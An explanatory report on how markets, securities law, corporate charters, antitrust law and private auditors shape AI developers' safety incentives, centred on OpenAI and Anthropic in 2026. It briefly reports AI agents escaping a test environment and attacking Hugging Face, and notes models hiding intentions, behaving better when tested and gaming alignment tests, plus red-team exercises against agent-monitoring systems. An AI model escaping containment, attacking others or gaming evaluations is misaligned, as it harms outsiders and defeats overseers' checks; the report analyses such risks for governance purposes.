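**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the market, both estimated from earlier trading. If α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market falls by 2%, the share should fall by 3%. If the share actually falls by 5%, the abnormal return is −2%.

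Few AI accidents fit this method. OpenAI was not listed when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it had no share price to track. The nearest substitute is research on companies that were hacked. In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004), Huseyin Cavusoglu and colleagues found that such companies lost an average of 2.1% of their value within two days of the announcement. For a developer worth $50bn, that would be about $1bn. But those companies were victims, and investors might react more strongly to a company whose own product had attacked someone else.

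A fall in the share price can also push a company to act less safely. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100bn of value in a day, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot included a wrong answer about a space telescope. Microsoft had presented its own AI search product the day before, so investors may have cared less about the mistake than about Google falling behind. A manager who drew that conclusion would release the next model sooner.

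Anthropic's shares moved in the opposite direction when it announced its training delay. ABC News reported that they rose 15.9% on November 30, 2026, to close at $106.45. The size of the rise makes it doubtful that investors were rewarding caution. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, so the company gained roughly $250bn of value in one day, more than 30 times what it earned in six weeks at its third-quarter rate. The shares had also traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate α and β. At most, the episode shows that announcing a delay did not set off an obvious rush to sell.

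### How a hidden risk becomes a securities claim

Securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them. People who buy shares under a prospectus can sue over a serious misstatement or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. People who buy later usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

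Suppose a developer assures investors that its agents cannot leave a test environment, although its staff have warned that they can. An agent then escapes and damages strangers' computers, the warnings become public, and the developer's value falls by $5bn. The strangers may struggle to prove which agent harmed them. The shareholders can sue much more easily because they have a documented statement and a daily record of the share price. The incident can therefore be costly for the developer even if no court ever makes it compensate the strangers.

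A company can avoid such a claim by disclosing the risk, even if it does nothing to reduce it. According to Chakravorti, the risk section takes up about 30% of Anthropic's 240,000-word prospectus. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and that possibility gives its managers a reason to say less outside the prospectus. When shareholders win, the company usually pays, so its current owners largely compensate other investors, and injured people who aren't investors receive nothing.

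Shareholders can also sue directors personally for failing to oversee safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a Delaware court let such a case go ahead in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5m, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. The settlement was small compared with what the crashes had already cost Boeing, but the case gave other boards a reason to set up safety committees and keep records of their discussions. Anthropic has such a committee, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company disclosed rising costs for insuring its directors and officers.

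Private companies face much less of this pressure because they publish less. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, made this point about OpenAI in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A stock market listing therefore helps safety somewhat, even if it also brings shareholders who want growth.

### What a public benefit charter changes

Directors of an ordinary company have considerable freedom to spend money on safety, because they can argue that an accident would hurt the business. That argument is harder to make when only outsiders would be harmed. A public benefit corporation removes this difficulty, because its directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

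The law lets directors choose safety but seldom forces them to. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2m if that is less. Someone injured by an AI agent can claim damages in the ordinary way but cannot sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Even a qualifying shareholder would probably lose if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could defend. Directors could defend either releasing a model early, because it might help patients, or delaying it, because it might harm people.

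Delaware also requires the company to report periodically to shareholders on how it has served the public purpose. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts more than their results. Reporting how many people work on safety, for example, doesn't show whether their work made the models safer.

A charter can also give somebody other than investors the power to choose the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this.

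### OpenAI's charter under pressure

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its duty was to the organisation's mission, and investors had no vote on its members. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

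The charter worked as written, since nobody disputed the board's right to choose a chief executive. But the directors could not make anyone stay and work for the replacement. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86bn, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. If the board had kept to its decision, it might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any researchers.

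The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a charter can protect safety. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the board's decision. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons. A board that published evidence of a specific danger might keep the support of more employees, particularly if it ordered a short delay and left a popular chief executive in place. Even so, directors now know that staff and investors can reverse their decision within a week, which may stop them from making one.

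OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the change, and they used that power to obtain conditions:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the company.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can even halt a release that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
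- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

The third condition is stricter than an ordinary public benefit charter, under which directors weigh the mission against profit. Aprill considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly distributing grants.

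The foundation also has a financial interest in the company it supervises, because it owns 26% of OpenAI and so bears about a quarter of any fall in the company's value. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill said that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to answer this concern. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as a director who may attend the company's board meetings but not vote at them.

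The order of decisions also favours release. An internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. The committee has to step in to stop a release. That takes more resolve than withholding approval would, because its members have to start the argument themselves, perhaps days before a launch that customers are expecting.

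### Who can say no at Anthropic?

Anthropic designed its share structure to keep investors from taking control when it went public on November 19, 2026. The listing raised $81bn, the most in history. The company divided its stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
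| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of most votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share normally elects the other three. Public shareholders can elect directors only if the founders fail to agree, in which case the founders' share follows the public vote. Even then, investors could elect only a minority of the board.

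Suppose Anthropic's safety staff want to delay a profitable model by 90 days. The decision could pass through four stages:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found this in the company's safety policy. Either could press for the delay at this point.
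2. If the case for release rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Either can then block the release by refusing.
3. If the case rests on something else, the trust has no direct say. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them.
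4. A majority of the board could then order the delay or, as a last resort, dismiss the chief executive.

The second stage is the most useful safeguard, because it applies to the argument a company in a race is most likely to make. But it depends on the managers' account of why they want to release the model, and it belongs to a safety policy that Anthropic has rewritten before. Sharma asks who would make sure the company obtained the approvals first.

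The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. The trust can fill only three of its four board seats on its own, because the fourth requires extra approval. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, found in early October that one of those three had been empty since May, which left the board evenly split between directors chosen by the trust and other directors. The chief executive could break a tie. Trustees who want the power to overrule management need to keep the trust's board seats filled well before any dispute.

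None of the four trustees specialises in AI safety, although Anthropic lists that first among the kinds of expertise it wants. According to Lichtenberg, they are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members may be better at noticing a conflict of interest than at judging whether a model is hiding its intentions, which they would need outside experts to do.

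Founder control protects safety only as long as the founders want to protect it. They could accept a fall in revenue without fear that shareholders would replace them, as in November. Their votes also protect them from being replaced if they release something too early. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $25bn at the end of November. After giving away 80% of them, as each has pledged, a founder would still have about $5bn, and might also care how much the recipients received. Giving shares away does not reduce the founders' control, because the special share carries its votes however many ordinary shares they own. Rijo also found that two charities had permanently given their votes to Dario Amodei.

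Outsiders have few ways to intervene. According to Sharma, ordinary investors who want to enforce the trust's terms in court must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. At the November share price, that stake could cost more than $100bn. Only a few of the largest funds could afford it, and a fund that had invested so much in Anthropic would have a strong interest in the company's growth.

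Anthropic has enough cash to delay a launch. Sharma suggests that every board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If a delay cost it a tenth of that revenue and its expenses stayed the same, it would lose about $1.7bn, nearly all of the quarter's operating profit. But that is only 1.4% of the $117bn that Zinner reports Anthropic kept from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale.

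Longer delays are harder because Anthropic has promised to buy about $800bn of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and must keep growing to pay for it. It also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, the process Amodei wants the industry to slow down. The founders may have kept their voting control, but these commitments limit how they can use it. The money from the listing gives them some freedom. For example, Google's purchase of about $10bn of shares halved the conditional funding that Anthropic could still request from it, so less of Anthropic's future funding depends on Google's conditions.

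The balance will change when the founders leave. Their special share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders cannot replace all the directors they elect in a single year. The trust's right to elect a majority of the board does not expire, which would make it the strongest power in the company.

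The company can amend that right with enough agreement. Before the listing, converting the trust's shares into ordinary stock required the consent of both the trust and large majorities of other shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If the trustees insisted on a delay that the founders opposed, the outcome might therefore depend on the employees, as it did at OpenAI. This time the employees could vote as well as threaten to resign, and most would own shares that could fall in value if the trustees won.

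## May rival AI companies agree to slow down?

Anthropic's founders can delay their own models but cannot make a rival wait. In the earlier two-company example, each developer gained $10m if both were careful but lost money if it alone was careful. A binding agreement would let each developer gain the $10m without having to trust the other.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI companies to pause their training runs for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed the appeal. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

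But companies can also use an agreement to avoid competing. Suppose each of the two developers would spend $100m on improving its model, just to keep its customers from moving to the other. If both skip the improvement, nobody moves and each company saves $100m. Customers pay the same price for a worse product, and nobody is safer. Rivals that restrict competition this way form a cartel, and their deal could have the same terms as a safety agreement, such as a promise that neither company will release a new model before June.

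### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model, as Anthropic did in November 2026, does not break it. Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways:

- **Illegal per se:** courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or limit output, without considering the reasons for them.
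- **Rule of reason:** courts weigh most other agreements, comparing the harm to competition with benefits such as a better product.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court made an exception and weighed the effects, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. It still ruled against the league. AI developers would find it harder to argue that their product depends on cooperation.

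Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies can therefore argue that an agreement improves competition, but they probably can't cite the $100m of expected harm that each safety measure in the example prevents, even though preventing that harm is society's main reason for wanting the agreement. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but no company can rely on that.

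Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their damages. Suppose an agreement to delay is worth $20m to two companies together but deprives 10 million subscribers of $5 worth of better service each. The damages would be $50m, or $150m after tripling, so a 14% chance of losing would outweigh the gain, even before legal fees. State attorneys general could sue too, whatever the federal government decided. Felstead argues that the risk of such suits discourages cooperation that courts would eventually have allowed.

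### From incident reports to a speed limit

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways developers could work together. The ratings in this table roughly apply the paper's reasoning, and the last row extends it to limits on the speed of progress.

| What rivals agree to do | Legal exposure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Low | A report can describe a failure without mentioning prices or plans |
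| Test each other's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Early access shows a rival what is coming and when |
| Adopt common safety standards | Low to moderate | Open standards are normal, but a standard can also shut out competitors |
| Delay a release when a model fails a test | High | Customers wait for a product, though the delay has a cause and an end |
| Cap the rate of capability growth | Highest | Customers get less all the time, whether or not a test has found a danger |

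If OpenAI told Anthropic how its agents escaped from a test, Anthropic could close the same gap in its own systems, and neither company would give up any freedom to compete. In 2015, Congress created an antitrust exemption for exchanges of information about cyber threats, which might cover such a report. It is less likely to cover a report that a model hid its intentions.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could still fix the problems they revealed. But a competitor would also learn how good the next product is, which could influence its own prices and launch dates. An outside tester could reduce this risk by passing on only the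 safety findings.

Companies have sometimes used common standards to shut out competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the association that wrote the national electrical code, and voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they had no immunity from an antitrust claim. AI developers could similarly write a standard that only their own kind of model can meet, such as one that rules out models anyone can download.

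The exposure rises sharply once companies agree to withhold a product. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which works as follows:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for a remedy.
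5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, it runs little legal risk but has little reason to expect the others to pause too. A formal contract to pause would be much more reliable, but a court might condemn it outright. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

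A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold. But each is also evidence that the companies made an agreement, which an antitrust plaintiff has to prove.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and that would be an agreement. Felstead also notes that the conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

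A cap on capability growth would be the hardest to defend. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, models could handle tasks eight times as long after a year, compared with 2.8 times as long if developers agreed to a doubling every eight months. Customers could calculate what they had lost, and the companies could not cite a particular failed test to justify it.

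### How the dispute unfolded in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Earlier that year, senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The subject drew much more attention on September 12, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which need not follow in strict order:

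1. Outside evaluators work inside each company and check that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can see what goes wrong in today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the danger.

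He acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all responded favourably the same day, according to the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit.

Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman and Amodei could both be right, since companies can probably share incident reports without an exemption but would take a large risk by agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

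Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

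On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers and an order to end the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and use his request for a waiver as proof that he knew coordination might be illegal. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026),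 they do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

The case looks weak on the facts known so far. Executives who praise coordination have not necessarily agreed to anything, and the plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay, before any slowdown could have cost subscribers much. Lehane's remark may be the plaintiffs' best evidence, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The plaintiffs could learn more if the judge lets them demand internal documents. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

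Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because lawyers will now tell executives to say less about one another's plans. If a rival had matched Anthropic's six-week training delay within days, the plaintiffs would surely have cited it.

The companies found little support in the White House. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Amodei, however, had called for a narrow one. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

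### Would a slowdown protect the leaders from competition?

The "moat-digging" charge is a version of an older worry, regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion column by a technology adviser, applies it to Amodei's proposals for compulsory testing and compliance rules. For example, a $20m testing programme would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20bn, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20m. Limits on open models would also reduce competition, because businesses that now run such models cheaply would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic.

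An antitrust exemption would make this worse. Regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones stop competing with each other, the combination that alarmed Ferguson. The leaders could earn money from their current models for longer and spend less on the next ones. Executives who met regularly to discuss safety might also learn about one another's prices and hiring. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. But the objection also applies to sincere executives, who can persuade themselves that what helps their company is good for the world.

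In an August post, Amodei wrote that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it consists of (Fortune, 2026). He also wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones (The Code/X Archive). California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500m in revenue. Anthropic also favours stricter tests for the most capable models, and a form of pacing that restricts those models but not the companies catching up.

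This is a good reply to the argument about start-ups' costs. If the leaders slow down and their challengers do not, the leaders' advantage shrinks, which a cartel would be unlikely to want. The reply is less convincing once a challenger catches up, because the challenger would then come under the same cap and could not overtake. The companies at the top might therefore stay there together. Exemptions for small companies also do not prevent large ones from colluding.

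Trump's objection to AI regulation is hard to reconcile with his administration's objection that it would protect the leading companies from competition. Huamani reports that Trump asked why AI leaders would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

The terms of an antitrust exemption would be more informative than guesses about anyone's motives. Companies that mainly want safety should be willing to accept government observers at their meetings, published records, a ban on discussing prices and an early expiry date. If they resist such conditions, the suspicion of regulatory capture will be much more credible.

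### Four ways to make cooperation lawful

| Remedy | What it could protect | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Incident reports, testing and open standards | Lawsuits by customers and states |
| Business review letter | One specific plan | The same lawsuits, and anything outside the plan |
| Narrow exemption by Congress | Whatever Congress lists, including a joint delay | Conduct outside the list |
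| A government order to slow down | Any delay the law requires | Side agreements between companies |

Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated, and Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance, which could explain when they would weigh a safety agreement under the rule of reason. A company can get a more specific answer by requesting a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan the company has described.

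Neither would have stopped the four subscribers from suing, because guidance does not bind judges or private plaintiffs. Guidance would still help with the safer kinds of cooperation, where developers mainly need reassurance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

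Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. Several preferred business review letters to legislation, which Congress might write badly and new technology might soon make outdated. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not keep the public safe. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name these respondents or say how many there were.

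Felstead suggests that Congress build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that qualifying research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example with 10 million subscribers, potential damages would fall from $150m to $50m, and the companies could tolerate a 40% chance of losing instead of about 13%. But the act does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead would extend it to restrictions demonstrably linked to a specific danger, through a public, temporary and reviewable process. This extension would suit a delay after a failed test much better than a general cap on growth.

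A law ordering every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Informal approval from officials gives companies much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices, and held that officials' tacit approval would not have protected them. It is therefore doubtful that the White House accord of September 2026, under which AI companies meet to develop safety standards, would protect any agreement on the pace of development.

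Guidance may be enough for incident reports, testing and open standards, where the legal risk is already modest. A joint delay or a cap needs a statute. A government order is preferable to an exemption because public officials, rather than the companies, would choose the limit.

### Cheats and outsiders

Even if the law allowed companies to agree to slow down, they could still break the agreement. In the two-company example, a developer would earn $40m more by secretly rushing than by complying. If inspectors caught half of all violators, the penalty would have to exceed $80m to deter them. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so companies could not count on collecting such a penalty unless the law changed.

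Inspectors would also have to see things that companies hide, such as training runs and models that only employees use. Amodei considers evaluators inside each company the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Anthropic adds that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

A developer outside the agreement could undermine it even if every member complied. If the members halve their speed, a year's worth of progress takes them two years, which gives them an extra year for safety work. In those two years, an outsider working at full speed makes two years' progress and closes a year of the gap. The members therefore lose a month of their lead for each month they gain, unless the outsider depends on copying them and slows down too.

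Amodei hopes a slowdown would provide an extra year or two. The companies in the agreement would need to be that far ahead of every capable developer outside it, and Chinese open-weight models were already catching up with the leading American models in July 2026. Without such a lead, a long slowdown would have to include China, which would take more than an exemption from American antitrust law.

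## Can private auditors check AI companies?

Companies that agree to slow down need inspectors, because each would gain by secretly rushing. Customers, insurers and investors need them too. For example, an insurer can't safely offer the hypothetical developer a $100m discount for its safety measure without confirming that it has adopted the measure.

Better information can change a company's decision about safety. In the earlier press example, a favourable report was worth $200m. An auditor who raised the accuracy of reports from 60% to 90% would increase the reward for being careful from $40m to $160m, enough to justify an $80m safety measure.

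Developers could publish the evidence themselves, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for holding some of it back because criminals or competitors could use it. Anthropic's alternative is to let outsiders see the evidence in confidence and publish their conclusions.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

People use the word "audit" for several jobs that need different kinds of access.

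| Job | Question | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | What can this model do? | The model, preferably with its safeguards off | Dangers during training and internal use |
| Auditing a company's processes | Does the company do what it promises? | Staff, internal records, monitoring systems and unreleased models | Whether the promises are good enough |
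| Certifying against a standard | Is the company safe enough? | All of the above, plus an agreed pass mark | Anything the standard leaves out |

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo stands to benefit from this conclusion because it is preparing to work inside developers, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

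Process audits can find problems that no test of a model would reveal. METR's *Updates* lists two examples from 2026. In March, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

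Certification is the hardest of the three, because somebody has to decide what counts as safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to game them. Cotra works at METR, so she is criticising expectations of her own field. Many proposed laws nevertheless depend on certification.

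### A market for regulators

The best-known design comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works in five steps:

1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and leaves the methods open.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to check those outcomes. Each has to show that it is independent and that its methods are good enough.
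3. Developers must hire a licensed organisation, but they can choose which one.
4. That organisation writes the detailed requirements and checks whether the developer meets them.
5. The government monitors the results and revokes the licence of any organisation that lets unsafe developers pass.

Recent bills call these bodies independent verification organisations, or verifiers for short. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that officials lack the knowledge to write good technical rules, while companies have no right to decide which risks the public should accept. In a regulatory market, elected governments would choose the outcomes and specialists would do the technical work. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such laws.

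Competition should reward a verifier that invents a faster or more accurate test, but it could equally reward one that passes everybody, so the design relies heavily on the government's power to revoke licences. Hadfield and Freedman point to American brokerage firms, which a private body, FINRA, regulates under a federal agency's supervision. But FINRA has almost no competitors, so its record is little evidence of what happens when companies can choose their regulator.

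Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants strict liability for AI developers, doubts that governments could oversee the verifiers. He argues in AI Frontiers that an agency would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments, and that an agency with that expertise would have little reason to outsource the work. He overstates the problem somewhat, since rechecking a sample of inspections takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them. Judging how well verifiers prevent rare catastrophes is harder, because the government would learn as little about verifiers from years without a disaster as insurers learn about developers.

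### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification for AI developers. A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write malware, for example, the victims could not sue the developer.

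A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or deceitfully, or failed to keep to the standards. The private body would check compliance at least once a year. A certified developer would also remain liable for its own use of AI, so certification would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face. If the government revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose protection, which would give developers some reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency.

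Suppose that all the harm in the invented example comes from misuse and that, without certification, courts would make the developer pay for the whole $10bn accident. Certification then saves the developer up to $200m a year in expected damages, so it will adopt the $80m safety measure if the standard requires it. If the standard omits the measure, a certified developer won't adopt it, because doing so would avoid only $20m in lost business.

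Under Ball's system, how careful a developer is depends on how good the standard is. Weil objects that a liability shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk by any worthwhile means with an incentive to do whatever earns the shield. His criticism is strongest where lawsuits already work well. Victims of misuse often can't sue because they can't trace their loss to a particular model, and in those cases a decent standard could do more to reduce risk than the threat of lawsuits.

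### What legislatures have done

By early December 2026, Connecticut had gone furthest.

| Where | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court | Law since spring 2026 |
| Virginia | A state commission to study the idea | Study ordered |
| Ohio | Verified developers would earn a presumption that they took reasonable care | Bill introduced |
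| California | SB 813, which offered a shield from tort claims to developers that met an accredited body's standards | Failed |
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers | Introduced in July 2026, not law |

The Ohio bill would protect developers less than a liability shield. Under its rebuttable presumption, a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design, because it would require developers to hire a verifier. Transformer reported in December that a revised version of the act sets no binding federal safety standards, so any verifiers working under it would have to get their criteria for passing a developer from another source.

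### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

In most of these plans, the developer would choose the verifier and pay its fees. Credit-rating agencies worked the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a security needed a top rating to sell it to cautious investors. It could show the security to several agencies and hire the most generous one, so a strict agency lost business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year, 83% were eventually downgraded.

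An AI verifier would face a similar temptation. Suppose it has five clients, each worth $100m in future fees, and one of them deserves to fail. If the verifier fails that client, the client leaves and the verifier keeps $400m of business. If it passes the client, it keeps all $500m unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses everything. Passing the client is therefore more profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 20%. A verifier with only one client would have no financial reason to fail it, however likely it was to be caught.

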